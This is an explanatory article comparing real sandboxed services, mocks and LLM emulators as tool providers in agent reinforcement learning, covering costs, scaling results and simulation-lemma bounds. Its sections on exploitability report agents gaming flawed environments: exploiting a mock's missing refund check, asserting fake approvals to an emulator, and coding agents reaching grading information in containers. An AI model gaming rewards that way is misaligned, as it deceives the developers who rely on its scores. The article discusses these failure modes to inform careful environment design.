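# Real sandboxed services, hand-written mocks or model-emulated tools: choosing how to supply tools in agent training

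## Three ways to answer an agent's tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that can use other programs, called tools. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, such as get_order("1042"). A program runs the request and sends back a reply, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Tools can be almost any software, such as a shop's order database, a mail server, a search engine or a command line. A common way to train agents is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the choices that led to better attempts more likely.

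During training, something has to answer each of the agent's tool calls. Developers can run the real software in a container, an isolated package that holds a program with its data and settings. They can write a mock, which is ordinary code that imitates the software. Or they can have a second language model, called an emulator, generate the replies. Many systems combine these methods. The agent learns from whatever answers it, so if an imitation accepts a request that the real software would reject, the agent learns to make that request.

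### How the training loop works

Each attempt starts with a task, such as "refund the customer for the broken lamp on order 1042", and a state, which is everything the environment has to remember, such as orders, payments and customer records. The agent calls a tool, which reads or changes the state and replies. The agent then makes more calls or writes to the customer until it stops or runs out of turns. Then a verifier, which may be code or another model, decides whether the agent did the task and turns that verdict into a number, the reward. The whole attempt, from first message to reward, is called a rollout.

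*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fully specifies such a loop. The state is a small SQL database, the tools are Python functions that read and write it, and a rollout can last up to 20 turns. The verifier's code compares the database before and after the rollout and passes the differences to a language model, which makes the final decision. A completed task earns a reward of 1, a partly completed one 0.1, and anything else 0. A badly formatted tool call ends the rollout immediately with a reward of −1.

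The reward has to change the model somehow, and for this Wang and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that scores each rollout against other rollouts on the same task. Suppose the agent attempts the lamp refund 16 times. Each rollout gets an advantage, its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

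If four of the 16 rollouts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed rollouts less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round.

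This signal carries little information, because a rollout of 20 calls yields one number, which does not show which call was the mistake. Only many rollouts together can show that, say, looking up an order before refunding it is associated with success. Wang and colleagues use 64 tasks per training step and 16 rollouts per task, or 1,024 rollouts per step, and train for up to 96 steps. That is up to about 98,000 rollouts and, at 20 turns each, nearly two million turns, for models that are small by current standards (4 to 14 billion parameters).

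Those 1,024 rollouts run side by side, and each needs its own copy of the environment. If two agents shared one shop, a refund by the first would change what the second saw. Each copy also has to start from a known state. GRPO compares the 16 rollouts with each other, so they must all begin with the same orders and balances. Otherwise the advantage would partly reflect differences in starting state.

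*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that Amazon runs to supply isolated environments to training jobs. At its peak, the service held 11,858 environments at once. Training jobs request thousands of them in a burst, which can overwhelm shared machines, and a job that times out or aborts may leave its environments running unused.

An agent needs different environments to practise in, as well as copies. When Wang and colleagues trained their smallest model on ten environments, it got markedly worse at outside tests, probably because it had overfitted to those ten. It improved with 100 environments and improved further with 526.

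### One refund, three replies

A customer who paid $40 for the lamp on order 1042 wants a refund. The agent adds an extra zero and calls issue_refund("1042", 400). It then calls get_order("1042") to check the result.

The first option is to run a real shop application, such as WooCommerce, which is open source and can run in a container. Its refund function loads the order, calculates how much of the payment is still refundable, and stops with the error "Invalid refund amount" if the request is negative or exceeds that amount. After a rejected request, the database is unchanged, get_order shows no refund, and the agent has an error message to act on. Because the limit is the amount remaining, once $30 of this order has been refunded, a second $30 refund fails. The rule is in the application's code, which reads the stored totals, so a developer who copied the database tables without the code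 would lose it.

When a refund is valid, the code saves it to the order, returns the goods to stock if the caller asked for that, triggers the notification emails and, once nothing remains to refund, changes the order's status. According to WooCommerce's API documentation, *Order refunds*, a caller can now send only a quantity and let the server compute the amount, but stores running versions older than 11.1 ignore this option and create a refund of 0.00. Few people writing a mock would think to include that behavior, but an agent that uses the option on an older store will run into it.

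Even here, the realism has limits. By default, the interface sends a payment company a request to return the money. If the order has no working payment method, the code deletes the refund and returns an error. A container with no link to a bank therefore needs either a test payment service or the payment request switched off.

A mock may be as short as this:

```
def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
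    if order_id not in orders:
        return "Error: order not found"
    orders[order_id]["refunded"] = amount
    return "Refund issued"
```

It checks only that the order exists. The agent reads "Refund issued", and get_order shows $400 refunded on a $40 order. This state is internally consistent but could not occur in the real shop. What the agent learns depends on the verifier. If the verifier compares the final database with the correct one, the rollout scores 0, and over many rollouts the agent still learns to refund the right amount, though it gets no error message to help it recover during the rollout. If the verifier checks only whether order 1042 has a refund, the rollout scores 1.

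Mocks can be much more careful than this one. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, the function that exchanges items in a delivered order checks the order's status, whether the items belong to it, whether the replacements are in stock, whether the payment method is the customer's own and whether a gift card has enough money on it. *τ-bench* leaves out some other checks on purpose. The airline instructions tell the agent that the tools do not enforce the rules on cancelling flights and that it must apply them itself. This works because the reward depends on whether the final database is identical to the one correct outcome, so a forbidden cancellation that goes through still scores 0.

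An emulator may have no order database behind it. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini answers each call. Its prompt contains the tool descriptions, the expected reply format, the conversation so far and one sample rollout. In one of the paper's examples, the agent requests a customer's details, which appear nowhere in the prompt. The emulator identifies the gap in its reasoning, then generates a "reasonable" record, including a street address, date of birth and credit card.

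Given issue_refund("1042", 400), the emulator will most likely write a success message, perhaps with an invented refund number. Unless the conversation has already mentioned the lamp's $40 price, the emulator has nothing to check the amount against. When the agent calls get_order, the emulator has to write an order from scratch that fits everything before it. That order may show a refund of $400, a refund of $40, or no refund. The earlier call is usually still in the prompt, but the model must work out the consequences of every past call again each time, whereas a database stores them.

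*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models emulate tools when they don't have to remember the state. It gave each model the full state and the tool's own code, and asked for the reply and the new state after a single call. On calls that change the state, GPT-5.4 matched the correct reply 75.7% of the time and the correct state 22.7% of the time. The state test is strict, since one wrong field fails the whole state, and no model can predict some fields, such as a timestamp from the system clock. Still, the agent sees only the reply, so a convincing "refund issued" can hide a wrong record until a later call depends on it.

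In Li and colleagues' system, o4-mini both simulates the tools and decides at the end whether the task succeeded. For example, it may generate a refund confirmation and then judge whether the customer received the refund.

### Where the boundaries lie

Real software can be live or sandboxed. A live service is a public one that the agent reaches over the internet, such as Gmail or a commercial search engine. A sandboxed service is software that the developers run themselves in a disposable container. Live services need no building and are perfectly faithful by definition, but developers cannot reset them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, a test of agents across 32 applications, point out that a realistic Gmail inbox with hundreds of senders would require hundreds of registered Google accounts, and someone would have to restore the inbox before every run. They kept some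 live services and replaced others with open-source software in containers, using Poste.io in place of Gmail and WooCommerce in place of Shopify. *GTM* (2025), which proposes an emulator instead, adds that live services answer slowly and charge per call, which becomes prohibitive over millions of calls. In the refund example, a live shop would also pay out real money. Live services make most sense for tools that only read data, such as search.

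Resetting a sandboxed service is simple by comparison. *WebArena* (2023), an early set of websites for testing agents, packs each site and its data into a container image. To reset a site, the user deletes the running container and starts a new one from the original image. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the system behind agent training at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. After an agent sets up an environment interactively, the system saves the disk, and any number of later rollouts can start from the saved copy.

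Mocks can be written by people or by language models. People designed the data formats, tools and rules of τ-bench by hand for two environments, a shop with 1,000 orders and 15 tools and an airline with 2,000 reservations and 13 tools. Wang and colleagues instead gave a language model a list of 100 website names and had it write 1,000 environments, which average nearly 2,000 lines of code each and have about 35,000 tools in total. Code that fails to run goes back to the model with the error message for up to five rounds of repair. This catches crashes but misses bugs in code that runs, such as a refund function that skips a check. When Wang and colleagues had two language models review 100 of the environments, the reviewers reported bugs in 74% and 83% of them, though many of the bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tries to reduce such bugs by having the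 model write the mock's code from recorded calls, including failed ones, so that the mock reproduces known errors as well as successes.

Generated mocks and emulators both rely on a language model, but they use it at different times. For a generated mock, the model writes the code once, before training, and that code answers every call. An emulator runs the model at every call, and the model can make a new error each time.

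All of these approaches were used to test agents before developers trained on them at scale. ToolEmu, published by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues in 2023, is the first well-known emulator. Yao and colleagues describe it as using language models to imitate tools and expose the safety risks of agents that use them badly. τ-bench followed in 2024 and became the model for hand-written mocks. Real execution took hold through programming tasks, where the environment is a code repository and the verifier runs the code. Li, Zhao and colleagues cite SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of real GitHub issues, as an earlier example of a dedicated agent sandbox. The current training version is *LEGO-RL* (2026), in which a coding agent works on a repository inside a fresh container for each rollout and the system then executes the result to check it. Testing is a far lighter load than training. Li, Zhao and colleagues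 can run all 108 of their test tasks on one machine in 70 minutes with ten parallel processes, whereas training at the scale of Wang and colleagues means starting 1,024 environments up to 96 times.

### What one would expect of each option

The choice between the options depends on five criteria. The expectations below are those a sensible developer might have before seeing any results, and some of them need correction.

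**Fidelity** is how closely the replies and state changes match those of the real service. A sandboxed service should have the highest fidelity because it runs the real software, but that software often isn't available to run. For example, a container running Poste.io reproduces Poste.io exactly but only approximates Gmail. Which of the other two options is more faithful probably depends on the tool. A hand-written mock backed by a database should beat an emulator on tools like the refund, where later replies must agree with earlier changes. An emulator may well be better for a search engine, because nobody can write code that holds a believable page for every query, and a language model can produce one.

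**Cost** includes both building the tools and running them. An emulator needs little more than a description of the tool, but every call requires running a language model. A mock takes work to write but almost no compute to run. Real software doesn't need to be imitated, but someone has to package it and fill it with believable data, and it uses memory for the whole rollout. Emulators are probably cheapest for a few thousand calls, and mocks for a few million.

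**Scale** also covers both how many copies can run at once and how many different tools the method can supply. Mocks should lead on copies, since a Python process with a small database file needs very few resources. Emulators should lead on variety, because adding a tool means writing another paragraph of text. Generated mocks come close on both, which is much of their appeal. Real services look weakest, though more because containers are troublesome to start and clean up than because they answer slowly. In a container that was already running, Yan and colleagues measured a median delay of 2 milliseconds for a command that does nothing.

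**Determinism** means that the same call in the same state always gets the same reply. Hand-written mocks should be the most deterministic of the three. Yao and colleagues implement every database change as a deterministic function, and their airline policy fixes the current time at 3 p.m. on May 15, 2024. (The customer in their test is a language model and does vary.) Real software is mostly repeatable after a reset, apart from clocks, random identifiers and background jobs. An emulator samples its words, and Li, Inan and colleagues run theirs at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Two agents that make the same refund call can therefore get different replies, and GRPO will attribute any resulting difference in reward to the agents' actions.

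**Exploitability** is how easily the agent can earn reward through a flaw in the environment without doing the task. GRPO makes this more pressing because it gives each success a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If one rollout in a group of 16 finds a loophole and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, its advantage is about +3.9, more than double that of each success in a group with four successes.

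Real services are probably the safest tools, since their code has already had to withstand customers trying to get back more money than they paid. An agent can exploit the mock's missing check. An emulator has no fixed rules to break, but it may accept whatever the agent asserts, including a claim that a manager has approved the $400. The weakest arrangement would be an emulator that also assigns the reward. Using real services doesn't secure the verifier, which is a separate piece of software with its own flaws. *LEGO-RL* reports coding agents that found shortcuts to the grading information inside real containers, and *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* warns about information leaking from the stage where agents build an environment into the stage where others train in it.

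## What each option costs

Whether an emulator or a mock is cheaper depends on the number of rollouts, and a short formula shows where one overtakes the other:

total cost = B + R × (h × s + n × c + w × a)

B is the cost of building the tools, R is the number of rollouts, and the brackets hold the cost of a single rollout. In one rollout, the agent uses a sandbox for h hours at s dollars per hour and makes n tool calls at c dollars each. The accelerators (GPUs) that run the agent also sit idle for w hours while waiting for tool replies, at a dollars per hour. The formula leaves out the cost of running and updating the agent and judging the result, which is roughly the same whichever option is used.

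Write v for the cost in brackets. Suppose an emulator has build cost B₁ and rollout cost v₁, and a mock has B₂ and v₂. The two totals are equal when B₁ + R × v₁ = B₂ + R × v₂, so the break-even number of rollouts is

R* = (B₂ − B₁) / (v₁ − v₂)

If the mock costs $1,000 more to build and saves 2 cents per rollout, it pays for itself after 50,000 rollouts. Costs that both options share, such as writing a list of tasks, don't affect this number.

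### The size of one run

The run by Wang and colleagues, with up to 98,304 rollouts over 96 training steps, is a convenient example. The best available figure for calls per rollout comes from a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which averaged 8.5 steps per task in the same environments. At that rate, the run makes about 836,000 tool calls. Sonnet's median was 6 steps, and a small model in the middle of training may give up early or wander until it hits the 20-turn limit, so the real total could be anywhere from 600,000 to nearly 2 million.

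### Building the mocks

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5 cost them an average of $57.09 per 100 samples. Describing the tools (names, inputs and reply formats) cost $23.74, inventing the sample data $13.75, writing the code $12.81, designing the database $3.59, writing the verification code $2.21, and thinking up scenarios and tasks $0.99. If a sample is one environment, that is $0.57 per environment and about $300 for the 526 environments in the training run.

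He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same pipeline, Agent World Model (AWM), and put its cost at $4.10 per environment, about seven times as much. The two figures cover different things, but none of the differences clearly explains the gap.

The verification code is one possible reason for the gap. Each environment has ten tasks, each with its own verifier. If a "sample" at that stage means one verifier, an environment needs ten samples, which raises its price from $0.57 to about $0.77, still far below $4.10.

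The choice of generator makes the $4.10 cost harder to explain. He and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3-32B, an open model, and allowed it eight calls per environment with at most 4,000 output tokens each. Even if it used all 32,000 tokens, a cost of $4.10 would imply a price of $128 per million, which is implausible for a model of that size.

Duplicates might explain the gap, but this is unconfirmed. He and colleagues count an environment only if its structure differs from all the others, and in their math and coding domain 2,048 raw outputs yielded 256 distinct environments. If the $4.10 covers all eight attempts per distinct environment, each attempt cost $0.51, which is close to $0.57. But they don't say whether it does, and the match may be a coincidence, since the products also differ. Their environments in that domain are variants of a Python tool server, while Wang and colleagues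 generated whole applications.

Judging by a third price, checking can cost much more than drafting. For *Orchard*, an open-source system for training agents, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) paid an average of $4.90 per task to have Claude Opus 4.6 create 192 tasks for a personal-assistant agent, each with its own files, tool server and test script. Opus drafted each task, another model attempted it, and Opus revised it based on those attempts. Wang and colleagues mostly checked that the code ran, and they accepted up to 10% errors at each stage to save money. Their $0.57 environments work most of the time, but a developer who wants fewer bugs should budget for more. None of these prices includes the researchers' own time.

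### Running the mocks

Mocks can need very little computing. In *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety project from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a language model writes the training environments as small Python simulators. Each simulator holds only the files, emails and other records that one task requires, and changes them by fixed rules. The developers report that these simulators need a hundredth of the memory and startup time of container environments such as SWE-bench's, and that a standard 8-core machine can run more than 10,000 of them at once.

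The figure of 10,000 simulators is believable because a simulator is idle while the agent writes its next call. But the memory comparison probably uses a small container as its baseline. If a container takes 8 GB, a common size to rent, a simulator using a hundredth of that takes 80 MB, and 10,000 of them would need 800 GB, far more than an ordinary 8-core machine has.

If the environments for each step of the AWM run stay up for ten minutes, the time limit that Peng and colleagues gave each rollout of their assistant agent, the 96 steps take 16 hours. Peng and colleagues paid $0.824 an hour for a 16-core machine, so one machine would cost about $13 for the run. AWM's servers are heavier than AgentDoG's simulators, but even ten machines would cost about $130. Wang and colleagues paid more than that for the judge, about $1.80 per step or $173 over the run.

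### Renting containers

Real software usually needs a container for each rollout, and cloud providers charge for containers by the hour. At ten minutes per rollout, the AWM run would use 16,384 container-hours. Peng and colleagues compared prices in April 2026 for a container with 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory:

| Provider | Price per container-hour | 16,384 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Modal | $0.335 | $5,490 |
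| E2B or Daytona | $0.230 | $3,770 |
| Orchard, ordinary cloud machines | $0.109 | $1,790 |
| Orchard, spot machines | $0.022 | $360 |

Modal, E2B and Daytona run the containers for the customer. With Orchard, developers rent whole machines and manage the containers themselves, so they also pay for somebody's time to keep the cluster running, a cost the table omits. Spot machines are spare capacity that the cloud provider sells cheaply and can take back at short notice. The spot price looks slightly too low because it matches 17 machines at the spot rate, but Peng and colleagues write that the coordinating machine runs at the full rate. Including that would bring the price to $0.027 per hour, or about $440 for the run.

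Containers cost money for as long as they run, including when they sit idle while the agent is thinking. Faster generation by the agent therefore makes real services cheaper but does not change the price of an emulator's calls.

The table covers only running costs, not the work of packaging the software and filling it with data. It also applies to mocks if each runs in its own container. Mocks are cheap to run because hundreds can share a machine, and isolating each one removes most of that advantage.

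Starting the containers can be slow. Wang and colleagues call startup a bottleneck even for their lightweight Python servers, so they prepare the next step's environments while the model is still updating. In a stress test, Peng and colleagues created 1,000 containers at once, ran four commands in each and deleted them. All 1,000 succeeded. The test took 26 seconds, and creating a container took 11.75 seconds on average, which is quick enough for a step of 1,024 rollouts. But the standard test cluster had 256 processor cores and about 1,000 GB of memory, while 1,000 containers at the advertised size would need 2,000 cores and 8,000 GB. Unless this test used a bigger cluster, the containers could not all have used their full advertised resources at the same time. The test shows that containers can start and stop quickly, but 1,000 busy agents compiling code would need far more hardware.

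### Paying an emulator

The price of an emulator's reply depends on the model and the lengths of the prompt and reply.

The judge's $1.80 per step covers at most 1,024 calls to GPT-5, or about $0.0018 each. This is probably near the low end for emulating tools with a strong model, because an emulator has to write out a whole record, while a judge reads a transcript and returns a verdict. At that price, 836,000 calls would cost about $1,500.

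He et al. priced DreamGym, which uses a language model to generate the environment's responses, at $0.04 per rollout with Qwen3-32B, or about $3,900 for 98,304 rollouts.

Developers can also estimate the cost from their own model's token prices. If each prompt takes about 6,000 tokens to hold the descriptions of 35 tools and the conversation so far, and each reply takes 500 including reasoning, the run uses 5 billion input tokens and 0.42 billion output tokens. Each dollar per million input tokens then adds $5,000 to the bill, and each dollar per million output tokens adds $420. At hypothetical prices of $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, the emulator costs $2,100, and a model five times as expensive costs $10,400. Input tokens account for most of the cost, so discounts for repeated prompt text would reduce it considerably.

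### Where mocks overtake emulators

An emulator still needs tasks and tool descriptions. In AWM's price list these make up $24.73 of the $57.09, so a mock costs only $0.32 more per environment than an emulator, or $170 more for 526 environments. If the same share applies to the $4.10 figure, the difference is $2.32 per environment, or $1,220 in all. With $0.0013 per rollout for running the mocks, the break-even points are:

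| Price of the mock | Emulator at $0.015 per rollout | Emulator at $0.04 per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| $0.57 per environment | 12,500 rollouts (12 steps) | 4,400 rollouts (4 steps) |
| $4.10 per environment | 90,000 rollouts (88 steps) | 32,000 rollouts (31 steps) |

For a run of 96 steps, mocks are cheaper in every cell, though only barely in the worst one. The unexplained sevenfold gap in build cost matters more than uncertainty about the emulator's price. Wang and colleagues trained their largest model for only 32 steps, and if mocks cost $4.10 per environment to build, an emulator could have been cheaper for that run alone.

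Mocks become more economical with reuse. The same environments were used for three sizes of model, and a team that repeats a run with different settings pays nothing more to build them, but it would pay for every emulator call again. For a quick trial of a few thousand rollouts, the emulator is cheaper.

### Waiting and failing

The last term in the formula, idle accelerators, grows with the size of the cluster. Peng and colleagues measured how long a command takes on average in four container services: 0.280 seconds in Orchard, 0.284 in SkyPilot, 0.747 in E2B and 2.046 in Modal. Orchard is fast because it sends commands straight to a small program inside each container, bypassing the cluster's central control system.

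In the worst case, every accelerator idles until the slowest rollout has received its 20 replies. Orchard then adds 5.6 seconds to each step, Modal adds 41, and an emulator that takes an assumed 5 seconds per reply adds 100. Over 96 steps, the delay totals 9 minutes for Orchard, 65 minutes for Modal and 2.7 hours for the emulator. At $2.50 an hour per accelerator, the rate He and colleagues use, the emulator's delay costs $53 on eight accelerators. On 1,000 accelerators it costs $6,700, which may exceed the bill for the emulator. Real systems avoid much of this idle time by letting some rollouts generate while others wait.

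Even so, accelerators sit idle much of the time. He et al. measured accelerator use in four kinds of training. In math and coding exercises, where a call took 0.9 seconds, the accelerators were busy 61% of the time. In software engineering, where a call took 6.3 seconds and the verifier took another 41 seconds per rollout, they were busy 38% of the time. Some of the difference may have other causes, such as rollouts of uneven length.

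Failed rollouts add to every running cost. If a fraction f of rollouts fails for technical reasons, each useful one costs 1/(1 − f) times as much. He et al. report failure rates from 7% in math and coding to 19% in software engineering, which raise the cost per useful rollout by 8% and 23%. About 4% of rollouts hit runtime errors in AWM's generated environments. Live websites can have higher failure rates. When Peng et al. collected examples for a web-browsing agent, captchas blocked all four attempts at 2,026 of their 15,601 tasks (13%).

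### What another environment is worth

A cheap environment is a bargain only if the agent learns from it. He and colleagues tried to measure how much an agent gains from more environments, more tasks, or more rollouts of the same task in the same environment. They varied one of the three at a time, measured the success rate p on tasks outside the training set, converted it to a loss L = −log p, and fitted a curve:

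L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

D is the number of environments, tasks or rollouts, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. The exponent α measures how fast the rest of the loss, the reducible part, shrinks as D grows. For Qwen3-8B on math and coding, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts. Doubling the number of environments removes about 25% of the reducible loss, compared with about 16% for tasks and 7% for rollouts.

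The environment experiment increased the number of environments from 8 to 256 while every run kept the same 10,240 tasks, about 2 million rollouts and 1,000 model updates, so any gain came from the variety of environments. In all 21 combinations of model, training method and domain that He and colleagues tried, adding environments helped most, adding tasks came second and adding rollouts helped least. When there were few environments, adding tasks achieved almost nothing.

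How a new environment differs from existing ones also matters. He and colleagues distinguish a new world, such as another code repository, app or website, from a new structure around the same world, such as different tools or error messages. The exponent was 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structures, about the same as for tasks. It was 0.07 when only the content changed, such as the starting data.

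The paper's most convincing experiment kept the number of environments at 64 but used more worlds with fewer variants of each. In software engineering, training on 64 variants of one repository led to a success rate of 18.0% on unseen repositories, while training on eight variants each of eight repositories led to 26.1%. With apps in place of repositories, success rose from 28.1% to 36.5%. These worlds were all existing benchmark repositories, apps and sites, and there were never more than 11 of them. For anyone buying generated mocks, the most important open question is whether training on an app invented by a language model helps as much as training on a new world, or only as much as training on a new structure.

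The exponents deserve less trust than the general claim that variety beats repetition, which is supported by the experiment with worlds and by the improvement that Wang and colleagues saw as they added environments. He and colleagues also calculated slopes from the losses without fitting a curve, and got 0.38 for the step from 64 to 128 environments and 0.37 for the step from 128 to 256. With those slopes, success would rise from 28% to about 47%. But in the calibration run for the same model and domain, success was 28.1% at 64 environments, 30.4% at 128 and 31.2% at 256. In that run, doubling the environments helped about as much as doubling the tasks.

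**Discounts for synthetic data.** He and colleagues also estimated what a synthetic environment is worth compared with a real one. They treat a mixture of real and synthetic data as if it were a smaller amount of real data:

effective amount = real + κ × synthetic

The discount κ is the value of synthetic data relative to the same amount of real data. With equal amounts of each, κ was 0.71 for AWM environments and 0.59 for DreamGym environments, so adding 100 AWM environments to 100 real ones is like having 171 real ones, and adding 100 from DreamGym is like having 159. κ was between 0.51 and 0.57 for synthetic tasks, and between 0.31 and 0.42 for synthetic rollouts.

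This is one of the few direct comparisons between generated mocks and an emulator, and it favors the mocks. But the comparison is narrow, because all of these discounts come from a single 8-billion-parameter model on math and coding, which don't involve services such as shops or mail servers. It is also unclear what "real" means there, since the 256 real environments appear to be the 256 left after duplicates were removed from 2,048 generated ones.

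As the share of synthetic data grows, success first rises and then falls. He et al. define collapse as success 5% below that of training on real data alone. This happened at about 9.4 synthetic environments per real one for AWM and 6.2 for DreamGym, and at synthetic-to-real ratios of about 3.4 for tasks and 1.4 for rollouts. AWM's success peaked at a ratio of 2.4 and fell to the real-only baseline at 8.5, so a developer who wants the best result should stop well short of 9.4. The figures for tasks contain a mistake, because they show success crossing the baseline at 4.0, after it has already fallen 5% below it at 3.4.

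He et al. attribute the order to how much each kind of data is checked against something outside the model. An interpreter runs an environment's code at every step, so gross errors show up. The model generates synthetic rollouts itself, so they repeat its habits. Synthetic data can still be useful past the collapse point, because the comparison is with an agent trained on real environments, and many developers have few or none. Wang et al. used no real environments, and their agents still improved on most outside tests.

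**Dividing a budget.** He and colleagues then combined the exponents, the discounts and unit prices into a rule for spending a budget C. The cost is the sum of environments, tasks, rollouts per task and model size, each multiplied by its price, with the price of synthetic data divided by κ. The best division is the one in which the last dollar reduces the loss equally wherever it goes:

α × K × D^(−α−1) = λ × price / κ

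where λ is the same for everything on the list. Their published solution is that environments should grow as C^0.34, tasks as C^0.27, model size as C^0.26 and rollouts as C^0.13. If the budget doubles, a developer should use 27% more environments, 21% more tasks, a 20% larger model and 9% more rollouts per task.

These numbers don't follow from the equation. Solving it for D gives growth in proportion to 1/(1 + α), so rollouts, which have the smallest α, should grow fastest and environments slowest. The published rule would also leave part of the budget unspent, because no item grows by more than 27% when the budget doubles.

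The training runs are better evidence than the rule. At the largest budget, He and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 rollouts per task, and it solved 51.3% of the test problems. The model solved 47.3% with an equal split among the three and 42.9% with nearly everything put into rollouts. Developers who can add only one thing should probably add variety, but we can't determine from this experiment how much.

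The exponents come from small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of the experiments had 32 billion. He and colleagues stand by the order of the exponents but not their values, and they say they have not tested larger models. A stronger agent may already know how a typical shop or calendar behaves, so another ordinary mock might teach it less.

He et al. estimate that new worlds are the best use of money until one costs about $40, which is 3.4 times the highest full cost per environment they measured ($11.80, in software engineering). This threshold depends on the same doubtful budget rule, so it is a rough guide at best. Generated mocks, at $0.57 or $4.10, fall well below it, but real software probably doesn't. He et al. think a single code repository with a working test setup and verifier already costs more than $40. At $40 each, 526 real services would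 cost about $21,000, not counting container rental.

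## What theory says about training on an imperfect copy

Mocks and emulators save money only if an agent that does well on the copy also does well on the real service. Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent practises inside an approximate model of its surroundings, have worked on this problem for over twenty years, mostly for robots and games. Their basic result, the simulation lemma, gives an upper limit on how far an agent's score in the copy can be from its score in the real system. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved it in 2002.

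### How errors add up over a task

The lemma takes one policy and compares its results in the two systems. Suppose a task takes H calls and each call can earn a reward between 0 and 1. Call ε_R the copy's largest error in the reward for a call, and ε_T its largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, summed over all outcomes. For tasks of fixed length, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard result, which is that the two total rewards differ by at most

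ε_R × H + ε_T × H(H − 1)/4

The second term grows with the square of H because a longer task has more calls where the copy can be wrong and more reward left to lose after each error.

A copy that always rewards correctly but answers up to 1% of calls wrongly has an ε_T of 0.02, because each wrong answer counts once for the outcome that should have happened and once for the outcome that did. Over 10 calls the gap is at most 0.45 out of a possible 10 points, or 4.5%. Over 50 calls it is at most 12.25 out of 50, or 24.5%, so a task five times as long has a maximum gap about 27 times as large in points. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this compounding as the reason some researchers let agents practise for fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model.

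With errors on 5% of calls, the bound for 50 calls is 61 points out of a possible 50, which is no limit at all. Lobel and Parr trace the problem to the standard proof, which adds a fresh error at every call, even for rollouts that have already gone off course. They track how much the copy and the real system still overlap. If the copy errs on at most a share p of calls, the overlap after t calls is at least (1 − p)^t, and the gap is at most

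H − (1 − (1 − p)^H) / p

Most agent training gives a single reward of at most 1 at the end. In that case, the same reasoning gives a simpler limit, 1 − (1 − p)^H, the largest share of rollouts that can have diverged by the last call. The table shows all three limits as percentages of the maximum reward.

| Wrong answers per call | Calls | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Single reward at the end |
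|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 4.5% | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 50 | 24.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 10 | 22.5% | 19.7% | 40.1% |
| 5% | 50 | 122.5% | 63.1% | 92.3% |

With a single reward, the limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls while errors are rare. It is higher than Lobel and Parr's bound in every row because one error can eliminate the whole reward, whereas an agent rewarded at every call keeps what it received before the error.

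Even the tighter limits are pessimistic for most tools. Lobel and Parr show that their limit is exact by constructing a case that reaches it, in which the real system gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the copy has a small chance at each step of moving the agent into a state with no reward and no exit. Few wrong tool replies are that harmful. If get_order returns a misspelt street name, the refund still goes through, and if it returns a false error, the agent can call it again.

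The limits also assume that the copy is as unreliable everywhere as it is at its worst. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as an emulator, 24.3% of its replies to state-changing calls did not match the correct ones. At that rate, the limit for a ten-call task with one final reward is 94%, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing. An agent might still learn a lot from such an emulator.

An agent trained in the copy can fall short of the best possible agent by up to twice these amounts, because the best policy may score too low in the copy and the policy that training picks may score too high, each by the full gap. For ten calls with 1% errors and one final reward, the shortfall is at most 19 percentage points. DreamGym's bound on policy improvement is related to this result.

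### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Developers can't check a copy in every situation, so they usually measure its average accuracy on recorded calls. For this case, Luo and colleagues give a second version of the lemma, which uses the average error on the recorded data and adds a penalty for the distance between the trained policy and the policy that produced the recordings. The penalty has about twice the weight of the copy's error. Because training changes the policy, accuracy on the recordings becomes a worse guide as training goes on.

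Training can also push the agent toward the calls a mock gets wrong. The short mock from the lamp example handles every refund correctly up to the order total and every larger refund wrongly. An untrained agent rarely asks for too much, so the mock might agree with the real shop on 99.99% of recorded calls. But if the verifier checks only that a refund exists, guessing an amount is easier than looking it up. Training then makes guesses more common, some of them above the order total, and the mock's accuracy on the agent's actual calls falls. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out more generally that a copy can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step that the agent learns to reach repeatedly.

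Errors that hurt the agent have the opposite effect. If the mock wrongly rejects refunds to gift cards, the agent learns to avoid gift cards, and its score in the copy hardly suffers. The harm comes later, when the agent avoids a refund that the real shop would have accepted. Other errors don't matter. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background, which a copy can safely leave out if it never affects the reward. The exact wording of a confirmation email is probably the equivalent in a shop.

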